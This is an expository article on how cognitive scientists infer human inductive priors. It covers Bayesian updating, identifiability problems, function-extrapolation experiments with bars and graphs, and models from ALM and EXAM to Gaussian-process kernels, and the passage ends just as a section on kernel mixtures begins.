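# Measuring human inductive priors with function extrapolation and iterated learning

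## Why data alone do not settle a prediction

An inductive prior is a learner's preference among possible explanations before seeing the evidence. Cognitive scientists study these preferences in people because evidence almost never rules out all explanations but one, so a person's conclusion depends partly on which explanations they favoured beforehand. To measure these priors, researchers ask people to continue curves, sort objects into categories, or learn from one another in long chains. They have since given the same tasks to neural networks and language models.

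Wilson, Dann and colleagues (2015) remark in *The Human Kernel* that a person asked to continue the sequence 9, 15, 21 is more likely to guess 27 than 149.5, although hypotheses that fit the three numbers perfectly can produce either answer. This is their expectation, not a survey result, but few readers will disagree. They don't give a rule that produces 149.5, but one can be made by adding (245/12)(n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3) to the obvious formula for the nth term, 6n + 3. The added product is zero for the first three terms and 122.5 for the fourth. The new rule then gives 523 for the fifth term, while the obvious formula gives 33.

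Any other number in place of 245/12 gives a rule that fits just as well, so the three numbers are compatible with any fourth number. Learning that the fourth is 27 does not determine the fifth, because adding a term that also contains the bracket (n − 4) can give the fifth any value without changing the first four. A learner therefore needs something other than the data to choose a rule. Griffiths, Christian and Kalish, in *Using category structures to test iterated learning*, use the term inductive biases for the assumptions about the world that let a learner choose between hypotheses the data support equally.

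### Bayes's rule

Probability theory gives the standard account of how such assumptions combine with evidence. A hypothesis, h, is any candidate explanation of the data, d. The prior, P(h), is the probability a learner gives the hypothesis before seeing the data. The likelihood, P(d | h), is the probability of the observed data if the hypothesis is true. The posterior, P(h | d), is the probability of the hypothesis once the learner has taken the data into account, and Bayes's rule supplies it:

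P(h | d) = P(d | h) P(h) / P(d)

Here P(d) is the sum of likelihood times prior over all the hypotheses, which makes the posteriors add up to one. It is the same for every hypothesis, so it cancels when one compares two of them:

P(h₁ | d) / P(h₂ | d) = [P(d | h₁) / P(d | h₂)] × [P(h₁) / P(h₂)]

The odds of one rule over another after seeing the data equal the odds before, multiplied by the ratio of their likelihoods. Both rules for 9, 15, 21 generate those numbers with certainty, so each likelihood is 1 and the ratio is 1. A learner who initially thought 6n + 3 a thousand times more plausible than the other rule therefore still thinks so after seeing the numbers.

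Griffiths and Kalish (2007), in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, work through a case in which the data are noisy. A learner must decide which of two languages a community speaks. Each language has one word, "Gavagai!" Speakers of both languages say it on seeing a rabbit, but only speakers of Language 1 say it on seeing a hare. Speakers get it wrong 5 per cent of the time, and the learner starts out 60 per cent sure of Language 1. If someone sees a rabbit and says the word, the learner stays at 60 per cent, because this has a probability of 0.95 under both languages. If someone sees a hare and says the word, the learner's confidence in Language 1 rises to 0.95 × 0.6 / (0.95 × 0.6 + 0.05 × 0.4), or about 97 per cent. If someone sees a hare and keeps quiet, it falls to about 7 per cent.

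Now add a second learner, who starts out 90 per cent sure of Language 1, and let both watch the same speakers.

| What the learners observe | Confidence in Language 1, starting from 60% | Confidence in Language 1, starting from 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 rabbits, the word each time | 60% | 90% |
| One hare, silence | 7% | 32% |
| Two hares, silence | 0.4% | 2.4% |
| Three hares, silence | 0.02% | 0.13% |

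An experimenter who wants to see how these learners differ should show them rabbits, because even a hundred rabbits leave the original gap between them unchanged. After three hares shown in silence, both learners will answer "Language 2" practically every time, and their answers no longer show that they started with different priors. *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2021) describes the same effect more generally, stating that the likelihood dominates the prior as observations accumulate. The exception is a hypothesis with a prior of exactly zero, which stays at zero whatever the evidence. Wilson and colleagues use "support" for the set of solutions that a learner considers possible at all, and distinguish this from which solutions the learner finds likely.

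They also report that 27 comes out millions of times more probable than 149.5 even if the prior odds are equal, which seems to contradict all this. But that calculation, which follows an argument of the physicist David MacKay, treats a hypothesis as a whole family of rules with adjustable numbers and averages its likelihood over all the settings. For example, a family of sequences that start at a whole number from 1 to 50 and rise by a fixed whole-number step from 1 to 25 has 1,250 members. If they are equally probable, the family gives 9, 15, 21 a probability of 1 in 1,250. A family that allows any three whole numbers from 1 to 100, all equally probable, gives the same sequence a probability of one in a million. With even prior odds, the first family is therefore 800 times more probable than the second. This result depends on how probability is spread over the members of each family, and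 that choice is itself a prior. The single rules that fit the data still have equal likelihoods.

### What kind of thing a prior is

A person's prior need not be innate. Griffiths and Kalish take this view even of language, where claims of innate constraint have a long history. They use "prior" to cover every factor that makes a hypothesis easy or hard for a learner to adopt. These factors may include innate constraints, limits on working memory, the biases of a general-purpose learning method, and knowledge from other domains. For example, someone who continues 9, 15, 21 with 27 has usually had years of school arithmetic, and that schooling is part of their prior because it came before they saw the three numbers.

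They also suggest thinking of a prior as the amount of evidence a learner would need before adopting a hypothesis. In the two-language case, one silent hare is enough to make a learner who began 90 per cent sure of Language 1 favour Language 2. A learner who began 96 per cent sure still leans towards Language 1 after one silent hare, at about 56 per cent, and needs a second to switch.

A prior can describe how a learner chooses without existing anywhere as a table of probabilities. Griffiths and Kalish use Bayes's rule to describe the problem a learner faces and a good solution to it. They don't claim that people keep a list of hypotheses in their heads and update it. Cheng, Griffiths and Snell (2026) take the same position about language models in *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions*. They estimate a surrogate prior, a small set of numbers that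 summarizes a model's preferences, and stress that it does not represent an object stored inside the model. In both cases a researcher observes choices and infers which prior would account for them.

### The identification problem

To infer a learner's prior from their choices, a researcher also has to assume a likelihood, which describes how the learner thinks the data were generated, and a rule for how the learner turns a posterior into an answer. If either assumption is wrong, the inferred prior will be wrong too, but the model may still fit well.

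Griffiths and Kalish analyse two rules for choosing an answer. A learner who samples picks a hypothesis at random in proportion to its posterior probability, so a hypothesis with a posterior of 0.6 is chosen 60% of the time. A learner who maximizes always picks the hypothesis with the highest posterior, which gives the best chance of being right on any one occasion. Griffiths and Kalish support sampling by pointing to probability matching, people's well-documented tendency to give answers in proportion to their probabilities. Wilson and colleagues also assume that people's predictions are samples from a posterior.

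The prior a researcher infers from behaviour depends heavily on the rule people use to choose an answer. Suppose a person who has seen only rabbits answers "Language 1" on 80 per cent of trials. If the person samples, the prior is 0.8. If the person sharpens the odds before answering, say by squaring them, the observed odds of 4 to 1 imply prior odds of 2 to 1, or a prior of 0.67. A maximizer would never produce an 80 per cent split. With the 5 per cent error rate, maximizers whose priors for Language 1 lie anywhere between 0.5 and 0.95 give identical answers after any single observation, so the researcher learns which language they favour but almost nothing about how strongly. Whether a chain in which each learner learns from the previous one comes to reflect the learners' prior also depends on whether they sample or maximize.

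Errors in the likelihood cause similar problems. Suppose a person estimates a length from a blurry glimpse and shifts the estimate towards common lengths. If the blur has a standard deviation of 1 and the person's prior has a standard deviation of 2, the best estimate gives the glimpse a weight of 4/5 and the prior 1/5. Standard deviations of 3 and 6, respectively, give the same weights. Two such people would give the same answers on average, and only the scatter of their answers could distinguish them, but an unsteady hand also adds to the scatter. *Inverse decision-making using neural amortized Bayesian actors* (2024) reports this trade-off between sensory noise and prior uncertainty in such fitted models. It proposes measuring the noise in a separate test and holding it fixed.

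Acerbi, Ma and Vijayakumar (2014), in *A Framework for Testing Identifiability of Bayesian Models of Perception*, warned that different combinations of prior, likelihood and loss function can lead to results that no experiment would distinguish. A loss function sets the penalty for errors of each size, and so determines the answer a person should give based on a posterior. Hahn, Wang and Wei (2026), in *Identifiability of Bayesian models of perception*, have since worked out much of the trade-off between prior and loss function exactly, for tasks in which people estimate a quantity such as the tilt of a line. They consider losses that grow as the error raised to a power p, with p = 2 for squared error. When sensory noise is small and equal on all trials, an observer with loss exponent p₁ and one prior behaves just like an observer with exponent p₂ whose prior is the first one multiplied by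 J^((p₂ − p₁)/4), where J measures how precisely the senses register each value of the quantity. Unless J is the same for every value, the two priors differ, and the data do not determine which is correct.

To separate the prior from the loss, Hahn and colleagues propose testing people at several levels of noise, for instance by showing the line for different lengths of time. Different pairs of prior and loss usually imply different changes in the errors as the noise grows, so the researcher can rule most of them out. One exception is a model that psychologists often use for judgements of magnitude, in which precision falls in proportion to the magnitude and the prior is lognormal. In that model, prior and loss cannot be separated at any noise level, so Hahn and colleagues suggest changing the range of stimuli that people are used to.

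Cheng and colleagues address this difficulty by focusing on the evidence. Taking logarithms of the odds form of Bayes's rule turns the multiplication into a sum, and they assume that a language model's log-odds between two answers are its prior log-odds plus a term for the evidence in the prompt, plus noise. The evidence term is difficult because a researcher must supply it, but in one of their tasks it is zero. They ask a model how far each letter of a coded message has moved along the alphabet, from 0 to 25 places, but the "message" is a string of random letters. No shift has better support than another, so any steady preference among the 26 answers must come from the model. This is the rabbit strategy again, and it removes the need to guess how the model weighs evidence, but it still relies on treating the model's output probabilities as a posterior.

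### The two priors of a neural network

For a neural network, a researcher also has to specify which learning process the prior belongs to. A network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, and training changes them until the outputs match the training examples. This is called in-weights learning. Many settings of the weights would match the same examples, and which one training reaches depends on the network's architecture, its starting weights and the training procedure. *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* treats the architecture's contribution as a set of assumptions about the function to be learned, made before any observation. Griffiths and Kalish note that gradient descent, the usual training procedure, can be interpreted as a form of maximizing.

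A language model, a network that learns to predict the next piece of a text, can also learn without any change to its weights. If a user types a few examples into the prompt, such as "9, 15, 21", the model continues the pattern. This is called in-context learning, and *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) models it as inference about which hidden concept lies behind the text so far. Chan, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022) argue in *Transformers generalize differently from information stored in context vs weights* that transformers, the architecture behind today's language models, have a different inductive bias when they learn from the prompt than when they learn through changes to their weights.

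The in-context prior comes from the earlier training. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that when a model trains on many small tasks, the mixture of tasks serves as the prior, and a model that predicts well across the mixture will approximate Bayesian prediction without explicitly applying Bayes's rule to a written-down prior. For example, every task might be a straight line through the origin, with slopes that vary around zero, and the prompt might contain one noisy example with an input of 1 and an output of 3. The best estimate of the slope is 3/(1 + λ), where λ is the variance of the noise divided by the variance of the slopes. If both variances are 1, the estimate is 1.5. If the variance of the slopes is 9 instead, the estimate is 2.7. Two models with the same architecture would therefore make different predictions from the same prompt if they had trained on these different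 sets of tasks.

A network's behavior when it learns from scratch is a poor guide to how it will treat a prompt after long training. Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025), in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, argue that pretrained networks can have entirely different inductive biases from networks trained from scratch. As an example of an inductive bias, they describe a learner who is told that the string "1,2 -> 3" is valid and must guess another valid string. A learner who thinks of the number line may offer "3,4 -> 5", and one who looks for shared characters may offer "3,4 -> 3". A researcher would find a network's in-weights prior by training fresh networks on ambiguous examples and seeing what they learn, and its in-context prior by giving ambiguous prompts to a finished model. The researcher also has some control over how the finished model chooses its answers.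 A language model can draw its next words at random from its output probabilities, which resembles sampling, or always produce the most probable ones, which resembles maximizing.

Both priors matter most for off-distribution inputs, which are unlike those a model was trained on. Rival hypotheses that fit the training data equally well give the same answers on that data, so it makes no practical difference there which one the network has learned. A network trained only on rabbits can be right about every rabbit and still have learned either language, and the difference will show only when it is given a hare. The same holds for an imitator, a model trained to reproduce what people do or write, because the record of human behaviour covers only situations that people have already met.

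## How people extrapolate functions beyond the data

Function learning means learning from examples how one continuous quantity depends on another, such as how quickly an unfamiliar car accelerates as the driver presses the pedal. Psychologists usually teach people such a relation over part of the input range, then test them on new inputs either between those they have seen (interpolation) or outside that range (extrapolation). In interpolation, examples on both sides leave little room for disagreement. Outside the training range, curves that fit every example can be far apart, so a person's answers depend much more on what they expected before training.

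### The bar-length experiment

DeLosh, Busemeyer and McDaniel (1997), in *Extrapolation*, tested 108 undergraduates at Purdue University. Each student tried to learn how the amount of an unknown substance affects people's level of arousal. On every trial a computer screen showed three horizontal bars. The first, marked from 0 to 100, filled to show the amount. The student used the arrow keys to fill the second bar, marked from 0 to 250, to the level of arousal they expected. When they pressed the space bar, the third bar filled to the correct level, and the screen showed the size of their error and a score. After 200 of these trials and a minute's break, the students did a test they had not been told about, which consisted of 45 more trials without feedback.

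All the amounts in training were between 30 and 70. The test used 45 new amounts, with 15 from that range, 15 from below it (1 to 29) and 15 from above it (71 to 99).

Each student learned one of three functions. In the linear condition, arousal was 2.2 times the amount plus 30. In the quadratic condition, it was 210 − (x − 50)²/12 for an amount x, an arch that peaks at x = 50. In the exponential condition, it rose steeply at first and then levelled off towards 200. DeLosh and colleagues also varied how many different pairs of amount and arousal the students saw: 8 pairs 25 times each, 20 pairs 10 times each, or 50 pairs 4 times each. They thought that people might memorize the pairs if there were few but look for a rule if there were many.

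The experiment was designed to test whether people learn a function by remembering pairs or by working out its rule. A learner who only remembers pairs, and answers each new amount with the response to the most similar familiar one, would never go outside the range of learned responses. A learner who has worked out the rule would be as accurate outside the training range as inside it. The students as a group matched neither prediction. By the end of training they were off by 2.4 units on average, and by 3.2 on new amounts inside the training range. Outside it, their answers went far beyond the responses they had learned and followed the general shape of each function, but were too low at both ends for the linear function and too high at both ends for the exponential and quadratic functions.

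Many students seem to have continued the arch in a roughly straight line beyond the training range, even though they had watched it bend for 200 trials. The true function falls to about 10 at amounts of 1 and 99, but the 29 students who extrapolated in both directions gave average answers of about 63 and 81 at those two amounts. A straight line that continues the arch's slope from the edge of the training range reaches 80 at both ends. The exponential curve also bends downwards, so a straight continuation runs above it on both sides, which matches the direction of the errors.

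Continuing a straight line would have given the right answers in the linear condition, so it does not explain the students' errors there. DeLosh and colleagues concluded that many students had not formed, or had not applied, even this simple rule. They suggest one possible cause is that the outermost examples have neighbours on only one side, so people may learn them a little less well and answer slightly too low. A slope taken from those answers would carry the error beyond the examples.

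The number of different pairs did not reliably affect extrapolation. In a second experiment, 24 students learned the same arch, shifted up 20 units. The story was about a plant hormone and plant height, and the instructions told students to learn each pair without mentioning that the pairs were related. The students overestimated the arch by about as much as before, so the effect does not depend on ideas about arousal or on an instruction to look for a relation.

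### Which relations people find easy

People learn some relations with much less training than others. In the 1970s the psychologist Berndt Brehmer found that people learn increasing lines more easily than decreasing ones, and lines more easily than curves. Curves that change direction are harder still. Busemeyer and colleagues reported much the same order in a 1997 review of later work. In *A rational model of function learning* (2015), Lucas, Griffiths and colleagues add that cyclic functions, which rise and fall repeatedly, are especially difficult. They list people's average errors in several experiments, including three from Byun's 1995 doctoral thesis, *Interaction between prior knowledge and type of nonlinear relationship on function learning*. Training differed between the experiments, so the errors are best compared within a row.

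| Experiment | People's average error for each function |
|---|---|
| Byun, 1A | linear 0.15; power function with rising slope 0.20; power function with falling slope 0.23; logarithmic 0.30; logistic (S-shaped) 0.39 |
| Byun, 1B | linear 0.20; square root 0.35 |
| Byun, 2 | linear 0.18; quadratic 0.28; cyclic 0.68 |
| DeLosh and colleagues | linear 0.10; exponential 0.15; quadratic 0.24 |

This order of difficulty seems to reflect expectations people already have. Brehmer also asked people how probable different kinds of relation are, and they judged the kinds that are easier to learn to be more probable. A learner who starts out favouring increasing lines needs little evidence to conclude that a relation is an increasing line, but a lot to conclude that it is a wave.

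Brehmer thought that learners first look for the right type of rule and then adjust its parameters. If so, a person's errors should drop suddenly when they find the right type. Anderson and Seow (2022), in *Discontinuities in function learning*, found such drops in some participants, though they call the evidence preliminary. Byun also found that people changed hypotheses abruptly from one trial to the next.

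However, difficulty is only an indirect measure of a prior. Lucas and colleagues note that errors also depend on the story accompanying the numbers, how many examples people see and in what order. Experimenters learn more about the prior from extrapolation, where the examples have less influence.

### Waves, patchworks and products

People can extrapolate shapes other than straight lines when the examples favour them strongly enough. Bott and Heit (2004), in *Nonmonotonic extrapolation in function learning*, taught people a cyclic function and found that they continued it with changes of direction. DeLosh and colleagues' EXAM model cannot do this because it extrapolates in straight lines. However, *Sampling Heuristics for Active Function Learning* (2023) reports that people often extrapolate linearly even after learning that a relation is non-linear, citing a 2013 study by Michael Kalish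 as part of the evidence. These findings suggest that most people give cyclic functions a low prior probability, but not zero, since no training could overcome a prior of zero.

People can also handle a curve by treating it as several lines. *Population of Linear Experts* (Kalish, Lewandowsky and Kruschke, 2004) studied knowledge partitioning, in which a person keeps separate and sometimes contradictory pieces of knowledge about the same thing. In three experiments, as Lucas and colleagues describe them, people's answers implied a belief in several overlapping straight lines, although a single curve would have explained the examples and nothing in the task suggested separate cases.

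Lewandowsky, Kalish and Ngang had earlier found something similar in firefighters learning how wind speed and ground slope affect the spread of a fire. The firefighters learned two relations, one for fires labeled as ordinary forest fires and one for back burns, which crews light on purpose to limit later damage. Someone who learns this way can strongly prefer lines and still fit a complicated set of examples, but their answer outside the training range will depend on which line they apply.

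Lucas, Sterling and Kemp (2012), in *Superspace extrapolation reveals inductive biases in function learning*, studied functions with two inputs. Participants saw two bars and adjusted a third. All 40 training examples lay on a single line through the square of possible input pairs, so infinitely many functions fitted them equally well, and the test covered the whole square. Each participant learned five functions in turn, including the product of the two inputs, the difference between them and the larger of the two. For each function, most people's answers across the square were closer to the true function than to any alternative the researchers considered. Many could also state the rule, such as "the larger of the two values". The groups were small, with as few as 11 people for some functions.

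The researchers also rotated each function within the square, and a participant learned either the original or the rotated version. For example, rotation might turn "the larger of the two filled lengths" into "the larger of one bar's filled part and the other bar's empty part". Rotating that rule raised the average error from 0.046 to 0.130, and for most of the rotated functions people's answers looked quite different from the truth. Rotation doesn't change how smooth or straight a surface is, so a general preference for smooth or straight functions can't explain why people did worse. They seem to favour particular rules, stated in terms of what they see on the screen.

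### Whether the bars create the bias

If a rule's difficulty depends on which part of a bar is full, some of what looks like a prior over functions may be a habit of handling bars. An obvious way to respond to two bars is to copy the length of one onto the other, and copying is itself a positive linear function. Brown (2012) makes this point about experiments in which people identify simple stimuli by giving the matching response. According to Lucas and colleagues, Kwantes and Neal (2006) found that people's extrapolations tend towards lines with a positive slope and an intercept of zero, which is what copying would produce.

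Copying could also make early errors smaller on the linear function. Suppose a beginner in the experiment by DeLosh and colleagues fills the same fraction of the second bar as of the first. For amounts between 30 and 70, this guess is off by 15 units on average for the linear function and by 74 for the arch. The students did make their smallest early errors on the linear function, but this could be partly because its values happened to lie close to that simple guess.

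The limits of the response scale may also matter. The linear function reaches about 248 at an amount of 99, and the response bar ends at 250, so errors there are nearly always underestimates. The arch comes down to about 10, and the bar ends at 0, so errors there are mostly overestimates.

Still, copying and the limits of the scale do not explain the whole pattern. At the low end, the linear function is about 32, with far more room above it than below, yet the students' answers were too low there as well. In the second experiment, the arch was 20 units further from the bottom of the scale, but the errors stayed about the same size. The exponential function never passes 200, so the students who answered too high at its upper end were not running into a limit. In a later study, DeLosh also found that people underestimate a decreasing line at both ends. Copying would have made their answers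 too high at the upper end, where a long input bar goes with a short output bar.

León Villagrá, Preda and Lucas (2018), in *Data Availability and Function Extrapolation*, compared displays directly. They taught each of 322 online participants a line, a quadratic curve or a wave. One group worked with bars, another clicked on a graph where each example appeared as a point and then vanished, and a third used the same graph with all the points left in view. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average extrapolation error was 0.19 with bars, 0.19 with vanishing points and 0.10 with lasting points. Keeping the data in view therefore reduced error, but there was no significant difference between bars and a graph. The estimates do not rule out a difference of about 0.05 between bars and a graph on the linear function, which is smaller than the 0.08 effect of keeping the data in view.

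The line in this experiment had a slope of 0.7, so that a pull towards answers equal to the input would be easy to see. People who could no longer see the examples did drift towards such answers, with both bars and the graph. When all the points were in view, many people continued the wave, and they continued the quadratic curve more steeply than a straight line would. León Villagrá and colleagues suggest that people relying on memory retain only a few of the examples, so their prior influences the answer more.

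The preference for positive lines therefore cannot come only from bars. The experiment does not rule out that some bounded displays contribute to it, because a square graph with the same range on both axes has an obvious diagonal, and following that diagonal is another way of copying.

### Rule learners and exemplar learners

Averages like these hide large differences between people. Of the 36 students who learned the arch in the first experiment by DeLosh and colleagues, 29 extrapolated at both ends, and at least some of them reproduced the function almost exactly. Five extrapolated at the low end only. Two did not extrapolate at all and, outside the training range, kept giving answers close to those they had learned inside it. Adding these two to the 29 raises the group's average answer by about 9 units at the low end and 8 at the high end. The students were all accurate in training and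 interpolation, so those results would not have shown that they differed.

Psychologists often call people who extrapolate according to the function "rule learners" and people who stay near remembered examples "exemplar learners". Trumpower (2005), in *Individual Differences in Extrapolation of Function Learning*, looked for a way to predict which kind of learner someone would be. He taught eleven students a V-shaped function and then gave them reasoning problems. Average extrapolation errors ranged from about 13 to 54 units. Students extrapolated better if they did well on matrix puzzles, which require comparing many pieces of information, and worse if they did well on a problem that can be solved by remembering a single analogy. With so few students, this is at most weak evidence.

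The labels also depend on the assumption that people who have learned a rule will use it. Said and Fischer (2021), in *Extrapolation accuracy underestimates rule learning*, checked this in an experiment without bars. Their 511 participants followed three bacteria cultures in turn, each shrinking faster and faster. For each culture, they typed predictions for eight time points, seeing the correct number after each, and then for five more without feedback. In the first culture, the true count at the last time point is about 194. Repeating the last number seen would give 1,076, and continuing in a straight line through the last two numbers seen would give about 649.

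Said and Fischer classified people by which of these patterns their predictions resembled, and fewer than 20 per cent counted as following the true curve. Participants also had to pick, from six graphs, the one that showed how the culture had developed. Two of the six had the right shape, so guessing would succeed a third of the time. Of those whose predictions stayed flat, 46 per cent picked the right shape, compared with 61 per cent of those who continued in a straight line and 65 per cent of those who followed the curve. Many people therefore noticed the curve but did not use it in their predictions.

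In a second experiment, some participants drew the continuation by clicking on a grid. For the two cultures, 50 and 57 per cent of those who drew appeared to have understood the curve, compared with 19 and 17 per cent of those who typed numbers. The figures for drawing fell to 20 and 29 per cent when Said and Fischer required the curve to steepen at every step. They also excluded 67 of the 232 people in the grid group for not clicking once per time point in the right order, which may have left a more careful group. People who typed did no better when they could see all their earlier numbers on one screen, whereas points that stayed on the graph did help in the experiment by León Villagrá and colleagues. A curve may be easier to see in a picture than in a list of numbers.

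A flat extrapolation is hard to interpret. The person may expect the quantity to level off, which would be a prior in the usual sense. They may instead have no view about new inputs and fall back on the nearest example they remember, or they may know the curve but fail to work out the next number. An experimenter who sees only the predictions cannot tell these cases apart and will infer the same prior in all of them.

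"The human prior" can mean at least two things. It can be a separate prior for each person, which takes many answers from each person to estimate, or a prior for a population, with probabilities that reflect how many people favour each function. The average answer may reflect neither. If half of a group continues an arch-shaped function correctly, to 10, and the other half stays at 200, the average is 105, which nobody answered, so a single prior that fits the average well would describe none of the learners.

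A person's prior also depends on what the quantities stand for. Byun varied how well a function matched what people already believed about the quantities in the story. Even people who had learned the training function very well tended to rely on those beliefs when they extrapolated. DeLosh and colleagues found that changing the story from arousal to plant growth made little difference, but their students may have had no firm beliefs about either.

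## Models that infer a prior over functions from people's predictions

Psychologists' first models of function learning describe the learning process and represent a learner's expectations as a starting state or a tendency to give certain answers. Later models begin with a prior, a probability distribution over functions, and use Bayes's rule to derive the learner's predictions.

### Rules, associations and straight lines

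The oldest models treat the learner as someone fitting a formula. J. Douglas Carroll proposed in 1963 that people assume a family of functions and use the examples to estimate its coefficients. In a polynomial family, the prediction for an input x is

y = b₀ + b₁x + b₂x² + b₃x³ + ...

Brehmer thought people try a line first, then a quadratic, then a cubic. Busemeyer, Byun and colleagues, in *Learning Functional Relations Based on Experience With Input-Output Pairs by Humans*, object that he never specified how a learner rejects a hypothesis, and that people can learn wave-shaped functions, which a cubic cannot follow. Polynomials also extrapolate badly. Suppose a function is levelling off, with values of 140, 173 and 188 at inputs of 30, 50 and 70. The quadratic through those points peaks at an input near 77 and falls to 177 by an input of 100, but people who learned a function that levels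 off gave answers that kept rising.

The associative learning model, ALM, contains no formula. It is a small network with a row of input nodes and a row of output nodes, each of which stands for one value. An input x activates the input nodes near it:

aᵢ(x) = exp(−[(Xᵢ − x)/σ]²)

Here Xᵢ is the value of input node i, and σ sets how far the activation spreads. A weight wⱼᵢ connects input node i to output node j, whose activation is the weighted sum

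oⱼ(x) = Σᵢ wⱼᵢ aᵢ(x)

The model answers with the output value Yⱼ with probability oⱼ(x) / Σₖ oₖ(x). Its average answer, μ(x), is the sum of the output values weighted by these probabilities. The correct output z then gives each output node a target, cⱼ(z) = exp(−[(Yⱼ − z)/σ]²), and the weights move towards producing it:

change in wⱼᵢ = α aᵢ(x) [cⱼ(z) − oⱼ(x)]

The learning rate α sets the size of each step. A learner's prior corresponds to the weights before training. To simulate someone who expects the output to equal the input, Busemeyer and colleagues set the weights between matching nodes to 1 and all others to 0.

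They ran ALM through experiments that others had done with people, keeping σ at 0.05 (on a scale where inputs run from 0 to 1) and α at 0.07. Carroll had argued that a learner who only stores associations should find a smooth function no easier to learn than a random pairing of the same inputs and outputs, but people find it much easier. ALM also learns the smooth function better, because each example strengthens the right answers for its neighbours. The advantage disappears when σ is 0.01.

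The prior also affects which functions ALM learns most easily. If the weights start at random, ALM learns increasing and decreasing lines equally fast, unlike people. If they start so that ALM predicts an output equal to the input, it learns increasing lines faster than decreasing ones, lines better than quadratics, and quadratics better than waves, as people do. ALM also learns better when the inputs arrive in increasing order than in random order, even though it doesn't test hypotheses. Psychologists had taken the same effect in people as a sign that they test hypotheses.

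With the same starting weights, the network produced the wrong order of difficulty for Byun's five increasing functions. It produced the right order when Busemeyer and colleagues started it from a line joining the smallest input and output to the largest. People working with bounded displays might well expect such a line, but Busemeyer and colleagues chose it after another prior had failed, so the good fit is weak evidence that people expect it.

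ALM interpolates well but can't extrapolate. With σ at 0.05, an input 0.2 beyond the last example activates that example's node at e⁻¹⁶, about a ten-millionth of full strength. The output therefore depends on weights that training has barely changed. In the experiment by DeLosh and colleagues, the students' linear function gives 228 for an amount of 90, which is well above the training range. A network initialized so that its output equals its input would give a value close to 90.

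EXAM, the extrapolation-association model, keeps ALM's network but answers differently. It first matches a new input x to one of the training inputs, choosing Xᵢ with probability

pᵢ(x) = sᵢ / Σₖ sₖ, where sᵢ = fᵢ exp(−[(Xᵢ − x)/σₛ]²)

The familiarity fᵢ is high for inputs that occurred in training and low for others, and σₛ sets how close a match must be. EXAM then takes ALM's average answers for Xᵢ and for a neighbouring training input Xₙ, and draws a line through them:

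y = μ(Xᵢ) + [(μ(Xₙ) − μ(Xᵢ)) / (Xₙ − Xᵢ)] (x − Xᵢ)

The neighbour is the next training input in the direction of x or, if there is none, the nearest one on the other side. EXAM's average prediction is the sum of these answers, each weighted by its pᵢ(x).

This rule reproduces how the students in DeLosh's experiment extrapolated all three functions, including their tendency to answer too high for the exponential and the arch. However, it cannot continue a wave, and its answers for each input cluster around one value, while people's answers sometimes split between two.

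POLE, short for population of linear experts, can reproduce such divided answers. Each of its hidden units represents a different line, and its learned weights determine which line it uses near which inputs. It can therefore fit a curve as a series of short lines. Kalish, Lewandowsky and Kruschke, who proposed the model, ran an experiment in which the examples lay on two parallel line segments with a gap between them. Inside the gap, many people gave some answers that matched one segment and some that matched the other, as POLE does when either line could apply. But Lucas and colleagues cite evidence that POLE extrapolates differently from people.

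EXAM and POLE both build straight lines into the learning mechanism. Neither model assigns a probability to a quadratic or a wave, so researchers can't use either one to measure how much more a person expects a line than a curve.

### A probability distribution over functions

A prior over functions has to spread probability over infinitely many curves. A Gaussian process does this by giving the outputs at any finite set of inputs, such as 1 and 4, a joint Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution. A modeller defines the process by choosing the expected output at each input, usually zero, and a kernel k(x, x′), which gives the covariance between the outputs at x and x′. If the covariance is large and positive, functions that are high at x tend to be high at x′ too.

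One useful kernel comes from straight lines. Suppose a learner expects functions of the form b₀ + b₁x, and draws both coefficients independently from a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The covariance between the outputs at x and x′ is then

k(x, x′) = 1 + xx′

The squared-exponential kernel, also called the radial basis kernel, describes functions that are smooth but have no particular shape:

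k(x, x′) = exp(−(x − x′)² / 2ℓ²)

The length scale ℓ sets how quickly the correlation between two outputs falls as their inputs move apart. With ℓ = 1, the correlation is 0.61 for inputs one unit apart, 0.14 for two units and 0.01 for three.

Once the learner has seen outputs y at some training inputs, Bayes's rule gives the average prediction at a new input x*:

m(x*) = k*ᵀ (K + vI)⁻¹ y

K is a square table of the kernel's values for every pair of training inputs, k* lists its values between each training input and x*, v is the variance of the noise in the outputs, and I is the identity matrix. The formula is easier to read as a weighted sum,

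m(x*) = β₁k(x₁, x*) + ... + βₙk(xₙ, x*)

where the weights β = (K + vI)⁻¹y depend only on the training examples.

For example, suppose a learner has seen the points (1, 1) and (2, 2), without noise, and must predict the output at 4. With the linear kernel, K has the rows (2, 3) and (3, 5), so the weights are −1 and 1. The kernel's values between 4 and the two training inputs are 5 and 9, so the prediction is −5 + 9 = 4.

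With the squared-exponential kernel and ℓ = 1, K has 1 on the diagonal and 0.607 elsewhere, and the weights are −0.34 and 2.20. The kernel's values between 4 and the training inputs are only 0.011 and 0.135, so the prediction is about 0.29, close to the zero the learner expected before seeing any data. ALM shares this weakness of returning to the starting expectation when an input is far from the examples.

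A Gaussian process also gives the uncertainty of each prediction, as the variance k(x*, x*) − k*ᵀ(K + vI)⁻¹k*. The table shows the predictions of four priors given the same two points. The rational quadratic kernel, here 1/(1 + (x − x′)²/2), is like the squared-exponential kernel, but its correlations fade more slowly with distance.

| Prior | Prediction at 1.5 | Prediction at 4 | Standard deviation at 4 |
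|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 1.50 | 4.00 | 0 |
| Squared-exponential, ℓ = 3 | 1.52 | 2.88 | 0.38 |
| Rational quadratic | 1.60 | 0.69 | 0.94 |
| Squared-exponential, ℓ = 1 | 1.65 | 0.29 | 0.99 |

The four priors differ by 0.15 between the examples and by 3.7 beyond them.

A learner can compute the linear prediction of 4 in two ways. One is to take a weighted sum of the new input's similarities to old inputs, as measured by the kernel, without using an explicit line. The other is to find the posterior over the coefficients, which settles on b₀ = 0 and b₁ = 1, and apply the rule y = x. The two methods always give the same answer, and this holds for any set of basic functions with Gaussian priors on their coefficients. Conversely, every kernel corresponds to such a set of functions, though the set may be infinite.

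This equivalence is well established in statistics. In *Modeling human function learning with Gaussian processes*, Griffiths, Lucas and colleagues used it to argue that rule-based and similarity-based theories of function learning are two ways of describing the same solution. Their model does not specify how the mind reaches that solution.

### A mixture of kernels

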